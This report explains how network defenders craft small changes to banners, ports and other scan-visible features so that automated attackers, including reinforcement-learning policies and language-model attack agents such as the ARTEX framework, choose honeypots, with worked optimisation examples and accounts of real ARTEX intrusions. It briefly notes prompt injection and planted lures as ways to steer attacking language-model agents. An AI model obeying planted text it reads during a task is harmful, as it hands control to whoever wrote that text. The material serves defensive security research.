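# Adversarial inputs that steer automated network scanners toward honeypots

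## Network scanning, target choice and honeypots

Adversarial inputs against network scanners are small changes that a network's owner makes to the information its machines expose, so that an automated attacker picks the wrong machine to attack. Usually that machine is a honeypot, a monitored fake system that has no legitimate use, so contact with it suggests an intruder. Network owners have run fake systems for decades, and machine-learning researchers have known since the early 2010s that a slight, calculated change to an input can flip the output of a neural network. The technique combines these two ideas to mislead attackers that use a model to choose their targets.

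"Attacker" here means the automated system that scans and attacks, together with whoever runs it. The "defender" is the network's owner, who runs the honeypots and crafts the misleading input. In most writing on adversarial machine learning, the attacker crafts the input instead.

During the reconnaissance stage of an attack, the attacker finds machines, open ports, services and software versions. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) divides reconnaissance into active methods, which send messages and interpret the replies, and passive methods, which only observe traffic. (In the title, "adversarial reconnaissance" means reconnaissance by an attacker.) Active scanning matters most here because the defender controls many of the replies.

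### From scan to host record

A typical active scan goes through five steps, and the free tool nmap can do most of them.

A network scan begins with host discovery, in which the scanner sends a short probe to every address in a range and keeps the addresses that reply. It then scans the ports at those addresses. A port is a numbered entry point on which a program can listen for connections. By default, nmap tries the 1,000 most common of some 65,000 ports, sending each one the opening packet of a connection. An open port returns an acknowledgement, a closed port returns a refusal, and no reply usually means that a firewall is present.

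The scanner then collects service banners, which are lines of text that many programs send to anyone who connects, often giving their name and version number. If no banner arrives, the scanner sends test requests and compares the replies with a library of known ones. Fingerprinting means inferring a machine's operating system, software or device type from how it replies. Operating-system fingerprinting uses lower-level details that the network standards leave open, such as the order of options in a packet header or the amount of data a machine offers to accept at once. nmap matches a set of these details against a database.

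The last step is vulnerability matching, in which the scanner looks up each product and version in a list of known flaws. Each flaw has an identifier (a CVE number), and most have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Nessus and OpenVAS are widely used for this.

For one neglected Linux server, an invented example, the resulting record might look like this:

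| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 10.0.4.17, up | Reply to a discovery probe |
| Open ports | 21, 22, 80 | Acknowledgements during the port scan |
| Port 21 | vsftpd 2.3.4 (file transfer) | Banner |
| Port 22 | OpenSSH 4.7 (remote login) | Banner |
| Port 80 | Apache 2.2.8 (web server) | Reply to a test request |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6, probably | Fingerprint |
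| Worst known flaw | CVE-2011-2523, severity 9.8 | Lookup of "vsftpd 2.3.4" |

The bottom row is the least reliable in the table, although it looks the most certain. CVE-2011-2523 is a backdoor that someone planted in the vsftpd 2.3.4 download for a few days in 2011. Clean copies of the program carry the same version number, so the lookup cannot show whether this server has the backdoor. An administrator can also change the banner in a configuration file. A defender who puts "vsFTPd 2.3.4" in the greeting of a harmless program therefore gives it a severity of 9.8 in the attacker's records.

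*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal model of deception that separates the attributes a defender can manipulate directly from those the attacker derives from other beliefs. The defender can manipulate the banner directly. The attacker deduces the severity score, so the defender can influence it only by changing the banner.

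Entries can also contradict each other. Roy and colleagues object that most game-theoretic work on deception treats reconnaissance as a procedure that always reveals certain facts. They instead model an attacker who updates a belief with each observation, using Bayes' rule. For example, an attacker might start with even odds that a machine runs Windows or Linux, then see a banner that points to Windows and a fingerprint that points to Linux. If banners are right 90% of the time, fingerprints are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 for Windows against 0.1 × 0.8 for Linux. The attacker should therefore put Windows at about 69%. A defender who faked only the banner on a Linux machine would still leave the attacker with about a 31% belief that it runs Linux.

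Some attackers rely on others for part of this scanning. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes attack frameworks that run nmap but also draw on Censys and Shodan, two services that map the public internet. These services' records may be out of date, since a defender's change appears only after the service next scans the machine.

### How an automated attacker picks a target

A target-selection policy is the rule or learned function that uses scan results to choose which machine to attack next. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as "attack the host with the highest severity score". A planner plans several steps ahead using an attack graph, in which each node is a foothold and each link is an exploit that leads from one foothold to another. Roy and colleagues mention two tools that build such graphs, MulVAL and NetSPA, but add that many of these tools need administrative access and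 that defenders are their usual users. They also cite work by Durkota and colleagues in which the attacker decides using both CVSS scores and an attack graph.

A planner can use the records to compare targets by expected gain. For example, a file server is worth 100 to the attacker and takes two exploits to reach, with success chances of 0.8 and 0.5. Each attempt reduces the gain by 5, and the second happens only if the first succeeds. The expected gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, less 5 for the first attempt and 0.8 × 5 for the second, which comes to 31. A web server worth 30 takes one exploit with a success chance of 0.9, for an expected gain of 22, so the planner chooses the file server. If a different version number on the second machine lowers its apparent chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected gain from the file server falls to 15 and the planner switches to the web server.

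Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written calculation with experience. The attacker's software practises on simulated networks. At each step it is in a state (everything the scans have shown so far), takes an action (scan this host, try that exploit) and receives a reward, such as +100 for reaching a sensitive machine and −1 for every step spent. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the software can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a standard method, each step corrects the estimate:

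Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, α sets how fast the estimate moves, and γ, a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the software values scanning a certain host at 10. The scan brings a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 50. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the target value is −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 27. After enough rounds, scan results that tended to come before success have high values.

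A real network has too many possible states for a table, so a neural network usually computes the values from the records. This lets the policy handle machines that were absent from training. However, if a honeypot's record resembles those of high-value machines, the neural network will give it a similar value, regardless of what the honeypot contains.

Language-model agents work in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The agent receives a tool's output as text, writes out its interpretation, and issues the next command. ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses), is built around such agents. According to Cisco Talos, an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. A shared graph stores the assets, findings and progress.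 The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. Attackers most often choose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

An agent of this kind may never compute a score for a host. It chooses based on text that includes banners, page contents and file names, all of which the defender can write. The choice can also depend on more than ports and flaws. The FBI's list of observed ARTEX activity includes taking an inventory of Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike Falcon, a widely used security sensor. The attacker presumably preferred to work on machines without the sensor.

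Where a policy does produce scores, something still has to turn them into a choice. One option is to take the top score every time. Another is to choose at random, with each machine's probability proportional to its score. Many learned policies use a sharper version of the random rule, the softmax, in which the probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. Imagine three machines: a payroll server with a score of 9, a printer with a score of 3, and a honeypot whose score the defender can raise. The honeypot's chance of being the attacker's choice depends heavily on the rule:

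| Honeypot's score | Top score only | Proportional to score | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 45% | 73% |

If an attacker always picks the machine with the highest score, raising the honeypot's score doesn't help the defender until it exceeds the payroll server's, after which the attacker always picks the honeypot. If the attacker instead picks machines with probability proportional to their scores, each increase makes the honeypot a little more likely to be chosen, but never certain. Language models also usually sample their output, so the same agent can choose different machines on different runs, even with the same records. An experiment with one run per network therefore provides little evidence about how such an attacker behaves.

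### Honeypots, decoys and honeytokens

Honeypots differ mainly in how much an attacker can do with them. A low-interaction honeypot is a small program that listens on a port, sends a plausible banner and perhaps shows a login prompt, with no real service behind it. One ordinary computer can run hundreds. A high-interaction honeypot is a real operating system with real services, isolated from anything valuable. An attacker can break into it, install tools and look around while the defender records every step. It yields far more information but takes more resources to run, and if the isolation fails, the attacker can use it to attack the rest of the network.

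A low-interaction honeypot can produce the same host record as a high-interaction one. It may therefore be enough to make an attacker choose it as a target, even though it will not keep an attacker engaged if they test whether the machine is real.

"Decoy" is a broader term than "honeypot" and covers any fake host, service or endpoint (an address within an application that accepts requests), including simple ones that nobody could break into. Han and colleagues, as cited by Roy and colleagues, sort deception techniques by layer: decoy services and false network maps at the network layer; "honey-patches" and fake web addresses at the application layer; and fake passwords and files at the data layer. These fake passwords and files are honeytokens, which are fake credentials, files or keys whose use raises an alert. No legitimate user would have an administrator password that appears only in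 a planted configuration file, so a single login attempt with it is enough to identify an intruder.

Lures are information planted to draw an attacker to a decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for web applications that combines decoy pages, fake endpoints, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. The decoys have no legitimate use because every decoy path must return a "not found" error on the real application, so an ordinary user has no reason to request it.

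Honeypots can catch intruders without misdirection. If five of the fifty machines on a network are honeypots, an attacker that picks at random will start with a honeypot 10% of the time. Misdirection means changing which target the attacker chooses, rather than detecting or blocking the attacker. Its purpose here is to raise that share well above 10%.

### Adversarial examples, with the roles reversed

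An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gives the output the crafter wants. The crafter adds a change δ to the input x of a model f, and the size of δ must stay below a limit ε. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer is enough, so the crafter only needs f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the crafter wants a particular answer t, so f(x + δ) must equal t.

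A forger might very slightly alter the image of a handwritten "1" on a cheque to fool a machine that reads the digits. The attack is untargeted if any misreading will do, such as a 4 or a 9. It is targeted, and generally harder, if the forger wants the machine to output "7".

Changes too faint for a person to notice can have this effect because there are so many of them. A simplified digit reader might decide between "7" and "1" with a weighted sum over the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, where each pixel lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. If every pixel shifts up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum moves by about 0.3. If every pixel instead shifts in whichever direction raises the sum, the effects add up to 784 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 7.8. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the crafted change moves the sum about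 28 times as far. A neural network is more complicated, but close to any given input it often behaves much like a weighted sum, and the person crafting the change can calculate the local weights.

Now reverse the roles. The input x becomes the attacker's host records and f becomes the target-selection policy. The defender, who plays the forger's part, chooses δ. An untargeted change succeeds if the attacker picks anything other than the payroll server. A targeted one succeeds if the attacker picks a particular honeypot. (This use of "target" is unfortunate, since the machines are targets too.)

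The analogy with images is limited because the defender cannot edit the attacker's records directly, and has to change the network so that a scanner records the desired entries. Pixels can take almost any value, whereas a port is either open or closed and a version number should be one that exists. Changes to real machines can also disrupt the services they provide. Closing port 80, for example, might make a web server unattractive to an attacker, but it would take the website down. The perturbation budget, which for images is usually a limit on how visible the change is, here limits how much the defender may change what a scanner sees, or how much expense and disruption the changes may cause. The defender has the most freedom to change honeypots, because they have no users to inconvenience. Finding the changes that make the honeypot the preferred target while using the least of this budget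 is an optimisation problem, which researchers call the feature deception problem.

The other difficulty is that calculating the changes to the 784 pixels required the model's weights, and a defender seldom has the attacker's model. Defenders usually compute the changes on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that the same changes work on the attacker's model.

### Two meanings of deception

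The literature uses "deception" in two senses. In network security, it means giving an attacker false beliefs about the network. Zhu and colleagues see the key idea as manipulating an attacker's beliefs to mislead their decisions. Their survey recounts an earlier division of the field, by Pawlick and colleagues, into perturbation, moving target defence, obfuscation, mixing, "honey-X" (honeypots and their relatives) and attacker engagement. In that scheme, "perturbation" means noise that a defender adds to data, often to protect privacy, rather than a change computed against a model. This kind of deception works on people, who have good reason to attack a honeypot if they believe it is a payroll server.

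Deceiving a machine-learning model means exploiting a weakness in how it turns inputs into outputs, and the information it receives can be entirely true. For example, a policy might have learned by accident during training to prefer hosts with an odd combination of open ports. A defender who knows this can open those ports on a honeypot without imitating anything, even though a human intruder would see nothing attractive there. Roh and colleagues cite earlier defences that exploit language-model agents' biases and limited memory. A defender can also use prompt injection, which is text in data that a language model reads and treats as an instruction.

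This report covers the overlap between the two meanings, which consists of fake assets whose visible features the defender has chosen for their effect on a model. A feature that steers the model toward a honeypot for no good reason can look absurd to the person running the attack, and a honeypot that would convince a person may have no effect on the model. How much this matters depends on how closely attackers supervise their agents.

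### Attack agents in real intrusions

Criminals and state-backed groups now run attackers of this sort. A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. Roh and colleagues report that financially motivated and espionage groups were using it by late August, and the FBI dates malicious use to "at least August 2026". Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Storm-0940, that have abused it to speed up network reconnaissance, credential attacks and the exploitation of web applications. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain in circulation.

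The FBI attributes a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions to ARTEX. The intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also links the framework to a compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, through its cloud backup service. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft blamed Storm-0940 for that compromise. In several intrusions, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, but most of its attempts failed.

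Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, including 1,608 that were live and publicly reachable at the time of the count. Honest testers presumably ran some of these systems. ARTEX is also far from the only such framework. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of another, PentAGI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a home-made multi-agent system that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" for what other reports call AI, treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks.

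It is less clear how far these systems run on their own. Check Point, which saw inside attackers' control panels, found that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. In the ConnectWise case, Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports traces of scripted tools steered by an operator, which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. The degree of autonomy matters for misdirection because an operator who reads the agent's findings can overrule its choice of target.

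The speed of attacks is the stronger reason for interest in the technique. The FBI notes that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic that may well set off alarms, but that the attack can reach its objective before the defenders have coordinated a response. Defenders set up a misleading banner or a well-placed honeypot before the scan begins, so neither depends on how quickly anyone reacts.

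## Computing a small change that makes the honeypot the preferred target

*Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the feature deception problem and methods for solving it. The model covers an attacker who finishes scanning, then makes one choice from one set of host records. Policies that act over many steps need other methods.

### The feature deception problem

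A network has n hosts, and each host has m features, such as its operating system, open ports and reply time. Each feature has a fixed actual value and an observed value, which the scanner records. The defender can set the observed value within limits, for instance by editing a banner or delaying a reply. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a Red Hat Linux machine with a database port open looks like a Windows machine with a file-sharing port open.

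All values lie between 0 and 1. A feature with several options, such as the operating system, becomes a group of on/off features, exactly one of which is on.

A numeric feature can move only a certain distance from its actual value. A reply that takes a few extra seconds looks like ordinary network delay, but a much longer wait looks odd. The model can also include rules against impossible combinations, such as a Linux machine offering ActiveX, a Microsoft technology.

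Each change also has a cost. If feature k on host i has the actual value x̂ and the defender shows x, the cost is η × |x − x̂|, where η is the cost of fully switching that feature on that host. The total cost across all features and hosts must stay within the perturbation budget B. A honeypot has no real configuration to hide, so its "actual" values are the ones with the lowest setup cost.

The attacker sees only the observed values. The model gives each host a positive score f(x), and the attacker picks host i with probability

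P(i) = f(x_i) / (f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_n))

The score can be any positive function, including a neural network. For most of their theory, Shi and colleagues use

f(x) = exp(w·x) = exp(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_m x_m)

where a positive weight w_k means that feature k attracts the attacker and a negative one means that it puts the attacker off. This is the softmax rule, with the weighted sum w·x inside the exponential. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) traces the rule to McFadden's work on how people choose between alternatives. As the weights grow, the attacker comes closer to always picking the host with the highest score.

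An attack on host i costs the defender u_i, a number between −1 and 1. It can be negative for a honeypot, because the defender learns something from the attack. Disguising a machine changes how attractive it looks but not how much harm an attack on it would do. The defender therefore chooses the observed values that minimise the expected loss

U = P(1) u_1 + P(2) u_2 + … + P(n) u_n

within the budget and the limits on each feature.

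### A worked example with three hosts

Suppose an attacker scores hosts on three features. An outdated software version has a weight of 2, open file sharing 1.5, and reply time −1, because slow machines are tedious to work on. A real server has the values (1, 1, 0.2), meaning that its software is outdated, its file sharing is open and it replies fairly quickly. A honeypot has (0, 1, 0.2), and a second real host has (0, 0, 0.2).

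The weighted sums are 3.3, 1.3 and −0.2. Their exponentials are about 27.1, 3.7 and 0.8, so the attacker picks the server 86% of the time. Suppose the defender loses 0.8 from an attack on the server, 0.2 from one on the third host and nothing from one on the honeypot. The table shows the effects of different changes, with percentages rounded.

| What the defender changes | Server | Honeypot | Third host | Expected loss |
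|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 12% | 3% | 0.69 |
| Shows the outdated version on the honeypot | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0.40 |
| Hides the outdated version on the server | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Does both | 12% | 86% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Runs four honeypots that show the outdated version, leaves the server alone | 20% | 80% in total | 1% | 0.16 |

Showing the outdated version multiplies the honeypot's score by e², or about 7.4, making it equal to the server's. If the defender also hides the outdated version on the server, changing two of the nine entries in total, the honeypot scores higher than the server.

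Sometimes the defender can't change the server, perhaps because other software reads its version number. Adding honeypots can still draw attacks away from it, and with four of them, the server receives 20% of the attacks. This figure assumes that the attacker scores each host separately, but an attacker that noticed four nearly identical machines might become suspicious of all of them.

Numeric features allow finer adjustments. If the honeypot already shows the outdated version, slowing the server's replies from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the server's share from 49% to 42%, but the delay affects everyone who uses the server.

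### Finding the cheapest change

In a network this small, the defender could try every combination. In a larger one, the method depends on the attacker's score function and on whether the features are numeric or on/off.

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard result that the smallest change that closes a gap in a linear score is the gap divided by the size of the weights. In the example, the gap between the server and the honeypot is 3.3 − 1.3 = 2. The meaning of "size" depends on how the defender measures the change. If the defender adds up the changes to all the features, the size is the largest single weight, which is 2 here, so the smallest change is 2/2 = 1. All of it goes into the version feature, as in the second row of the table. If some features take more effort to change than others,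 the defender should start with the one that has the most weight per unit of effort.

If the change is instead measured by the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one, the size is √(2² + 1.5² + 1²), or about 2.69. The smallest change is then only 0.74, spread over all three features. However, the honeypot would have to show (0.55, 1.41, −0.08), which is impossible because its version would be 55% outdated, its file sharing 141% open, and its reply time negative.

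Ignoring such limits makes the required change look much smaller than it is. Kulynych and colleagues tested this by trying to make a bot account pass as human to a model that detects Twitter bots. The smallest change that a real account could make was up to 26 times as large as the formula's estimate. When they required the model to be at least 75% confident in the wrong answer, the smallest change was up to 486 times as large as the estimate.

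A neural network has no such formula, but the defender can follow its gradient, which shows how the result responds to a tiny change in each feature. For the expected loss U, differentiating gives

∂U/∂x_i = P(i) × (u_i − U) × ∇ ln f(x_i)

The middle factor sets the direction. The defender should make host i more attractive if an attack on it would do less harm than average, and less attractive if it would do more. Because of the first factor, small changes to a host the attacker rarely picks have little effect at first. The defender takes a small step, moves any out-of-range value back into its permitted range, and repeats.

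This is projected gradient descent, a common way to compute adversarial images. Host records are tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning. Most methods for such data also come from work on images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 13 of 19 gradient-based methods as adaptations of image attacks.

The adaptation can produce impossible records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), attacks without constraints produced values as high as 247,739 in a group of on/off entries that should add up to 1. In *CaFA* (2025), Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule that a crafted record can break. Structure rules apply to a single feature; for example, an on/off feature cannot be 0.5. Relation rules apply to several features; for example, a web page cannot have 100% empty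 links and 20% external ones. Similarly, a machine that looks like Linux should not offer a Windows-only service.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' system learns rules about how features relate from genuine records. It then runs a gradient attack that limits how many features it changes and by how much, and uses a constraint solver to repair any record that breaks a rule. A defender could learn similar rules from scans of ordinary networks instead of writing out every impossible combination by hand. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model under attack, which a defender rarely has.

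When every feature is either on or off, the defender can treat the task as finding a route through a graph. In the method of Kulynych and colleagues, each point in the graph is a complete record, and each link is one permitted change, whose length is the cost of that change. The defender looks for the shortest route from the current record to one that the model classifies as the defender wants. Impossible records never appear because no permitted change leads to them.

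The search algorithm, A*, explores the most promising records first. To do so, it needs an estimate of the remaining change that is never too high, and the linear formula provides one. On the Twitter model, A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than a search without the estimate, and still guaranteed the smallest change. A looser version, which guaranteed only a change at most five times the smallest, ran about a thousand times faster. It still found the smallest change whenever the aim was only to flip the model's output.

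### Sharing one budget across a network

These searches change one record at a time. The feature deception problem is much harder because all the hosts share one budget. Shi and colleagues prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This holds even if each host has a single on/off feature and the score is exp(w·x).

The proof uses the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Switching a feature on one host corresponds to packing one item. The cost of the switch is the item's weight, and its effect on the expected loss depends on the item's value. A fast method for the feature deception problem would also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

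Without a budget or limits on the features, the problem is easy. The defender sorts the hosts by how much harm an attack on each would do, then tries every cut-off point, making the hosts below it as attractive as possible and the rest as unattractive as possible. This takes time proportional to n log n + m.

For the general case with the exponential score, Shi and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which all the formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers, and off-the-shelf software can solve it. They make the problem linear in two ways:

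- They replace the exponential curve with short straight segments of width ε, and use whole-number variables to keep track of the segments.
- The expected loss is a ratio, so the algorithm guesses a value δ for it and checks whether f(x_1)(u_1 − δ) + … + f(x_n)(u_n − δ) can fall below zero. If it can, a loss below δ is possible and the next guess is lower. If not, the next guess is higher.

The guessing stops once the remaining interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance. The final loss then exceeds the true minimum by at most 2ε² plus that tolerance. On randomly generated networks, this method handled up to 200 hosts on an ordinary desktop processor, while the version without guessing could handle no more than 20.

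A defender could probably solve larger cases today. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes how exact methods for one type of regression went from handling dozens of variables to hundreds of thousands in about a decade. Part of that progress came from algorithms designed for regression, so it may not fully carry over to this problem.

### Learning what the attacker prefers

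All of these calculations require the attacker's weights. The defender can estimate them by watching which honeypots attackers choose. Under the exponential score, the odds between two hosts s and t depend only on the features in which they differ:

ln(P(s) / P(t)) = w·(x_s − x_t)

Suppose a defender sets up two honeypots that are identical except that one shows an outdated version. If 88 out of 100 attacks go to that one, the estimated weight is ln(88/12), or about 2. Repeating this for each feature gives all m weights. The defender loses nothing when attackers break into these honeypots.

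Shi and colleagues prove how much data guarantees an accurate result. With m suitable arrangements of features, and on the order of

(α⁴ m⁴ / (ρ ε²)) × log(nm/δ)

observed attacks on each arrangement, the defender learns every host's score to within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, not a guessed loss.) The symbol ρ stands for the smallest probability with which the attacker picks any host, and α measures how poorly the arrangements separate the features. If each arrangement isolates one feature, α is at most 1.

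The number of attacks the theorem requires grows only polynomially with the number of features, but it can still be very large. With three features, two honeypots, ρ = 0.12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression gives about 320,000 attacks per arrangement. In practice a defender needs far fewer. A standard statistical estimate from the 100 attacks in the example puts the weight between about 1.4 and 2.6. Simulations by Shi and colleagues also needed much less data than the theorem requires.

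An attacker who knows about the learning could poison the data by attacking the "wrong" honeypots on purpose. A second theorem shows that the defender can still learn the scores to within a factor of 1 + 3ε if the attacker falsifies at most a fraction ερ/(4αm) of the data for each arrangement. With the numbers above, that fraction is one attack in a thousand. A small amount of poisoning therefore does little damage, but the theorem offers no protection against a determined attacker.

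A further theorem bounds the loss when the defender plans with learned scores. If the defender learns the scores to within a factor of 1 + ε, with ε at most 1/4, and then finds a plan within η of the best one for those scores, the true loss is at most 8ε + η above the minimum. With ε = 0.1, the 8ε term is 0.8, which makes the bound too loose to be useful when losses range only from −1 to 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers that term to 0.08 but requires 100 times as much data.

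For a neural score, the defender can fit the network to the observed attacks by gradient descent, though this may not find the best fit. With either kind of score, if the attacks on a honeypot come from many attackers, the defender learns an average of their preferences, which may be quite different from those of a particular intruder.

### Tests on simulated attackers

Shi and colleagues tested the full procedure on random networks with simulated attackers. The defender learned the scores from sampled attacks, computed a plan, and then faced the true attacker. With the exponential score and up to 20 hosts, the expected loss was less than 10% above the minimum. With a small neural network as the score and up to 50 hosts, the expected loss was less than 20% above that of the best plan they could find, but this score required much more data. In both cases the defender knew what type of score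 function the attacker used, which is a generous assumption.

Their case study of a credit bureau is more demanding, because the attacker follows a simple rule instead of the assumed formula. The network has ten real machines and no honeypots:

| Machines | Actual features | Loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mail servers 0 and 1 | Windows, SMTP, NetBIOS | 0.1 each |
| Web server 2 | Windows, HTTP | 0.2 |
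| Application servers 3 and 4 | Windows, SQL, NetBIOS | 0.3 each |
| Database servers 5, 6 and 7 | Linux, SQL, SMTP, Samba | 0.4 each |
| Database servers 8 and 9 | Linux, SQL, SMTP, Samba | 0.8 each |

(SMTP carries email, SQL is a database language, and NetBIOS and Samba are used for sharing files and other resources on a local network.)

The first attacker wants to steal data and looks for machines running Linux, SMTP and SQL. It picks at random among those that meet the most of these requirements. Without deception, these are the five database servers, and the expected loss is 0.56. The defender has a budget of 10. Changing the apparent operating system uses 5 of this; changing SQL, Samba or HTTP uses 2; and changing SMTP or NetBIOS uses 1.

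The computed plan disguises mail server 1 as a Linux machine with SQL. It must also hide NetBIOS there, because the model does not allow Linux and NetBIOS on the same machine. The plan also hides SMTP on the two most sensitive database servers. These changes have a total cost of exactly 10. The attacker now picks among machines 1, 5, 6 and 7, and the expected loss falls by 42%, to 0.325.

The plan leaves three real database servers exposed because the budget runs out. Hiding SMTP on those servers too would cost 3 more and leave the disguised mail server as the only machine that meets all three requirements. The loss would then be 0.1. Putting a honeypot in the mail server's place would eliminate the remaining loss.

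The second attacker is building a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and looks for Windows and NetBIOS. The defender only has to hide NetBIOS on the two application servers, at a cost of 2. The attacker then turns to the mail servers, and the expected loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

### When the defender has the wrong model

A defender who cannot observe the attacker for long has to compute the changes on a surrogate model. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) applies this approach to privacy. The attacker uses a classifier to guess which city people live in from their ratings of mobile apps. The defender trains a separate classifier as the surrogate and looks for the fewest rating changes that make it give a chosen answer. Changing at most four ratings per person on average reduced the accuracy of several attackers'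 classifiers by 75%, although the defender had not seen those classifiers.

Changes are more likely to work on other models when they flip the first model's answer by a wide margin. Kulynych and colleagues computed the smallest changes that flipped one Twitter-bot detector's answer and tried them on four others. Changes that only just flipped the first detector's answer also flipped the others' answers in 38% to 74% of cases. When the first detector had to be 75% confident in the wrong answer, the range rose to between 84% and 100%, and the average number of changed features rose from 2.2 to 3.9. A defender who is unsure how closely the surrogate matches the scanner should therefore make the honeypot clearly more attractive than the server, even though this uses more of the budget. Jia and Gong also suggest computing the changes against several models at once.

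Exact ties are especially risky. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study where to place decoys when the attacker follows the softmax rule. A parameter λ controls how consistently the attacker picks the best target. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ the attacker almost always picks the best target. The weights in the three-host example correspond to λ = 1, where the defender's two changes give the honeypot 86% of the attacks. The same changes would give it 65% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 2.

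Much earlier work assumes that the attacker always takes the best option and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Plans based on this assumption tend to make several targets exactly equally attractive to the attacker. A softmax attacker spreads its attacks evenly among them, including the ones the defender most wants to protect. On one 16-machine network, the plan's calculated value for the defender was about −63, but its actual value against softmax attackers was about −80. With a newer version of the severity scores, the difference was only half a point.

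Plans that allowed for some randomness did better in all 144 comparisons in which the defender guessed λ, whether or not the guess was right. Rahman and colleagues also tested the plan against 18 attackers, including some that followed the softmax rule and some that used other decision rules. The plan did better against 12, about equally well against 2 and slightly worse against the 4 that concentrated on the single best target. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from separate tests with altered payoffs. On the main network, with the newer severity scores, the advantage was less than half a point on a loss of about 77.

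### Disguising honeypots or real machines as well

In the three-host example, the best result came from changing both machines. One-sided disguise makes honeypots look real. Two-sided disguise also makes real machines look like honeypots, so that a cautious attacker avoids them. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an earlier game-theoretic model of the two-sided approach with two machines and two features. In that model, deception gave the defender a small advantage when both features cost the same to change.

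*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 48 people, so the results may not apply to automated attackers. The participants had passed a short test of security knowledge but were not professional penetration testers. Each had an hour to steal files from HackIT, a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. They earned 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot.

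In the default condition (14 participants), the honeypots had typical giveaways, such as an obsolete operating system, unusual open ports and slower replies. In the one-sided condition (13 participants), they had the features of real machines. In the two-sided condition (21 participants), the real machines also had the giveaways.

Honeypots attracted a larger share of the attacks in both disguised conditions than in the default one (p = 0.04 for the one-sided condition and p = 0.0001 for the two-sided condition). The share was highest in the two-sided condition, but the difference between the two disguised conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

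Results on the other measures were weaker. Neither the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots (p = 0.596) nor the participants' scores (p = 0.89) differed significantly between the conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the increase in files stolen from honeypots as significant, but the overall test gave p = 0.053 and the individual comparisons with the default condition gave 0.07 and 0.10, all above the usual 0.05 threshold.

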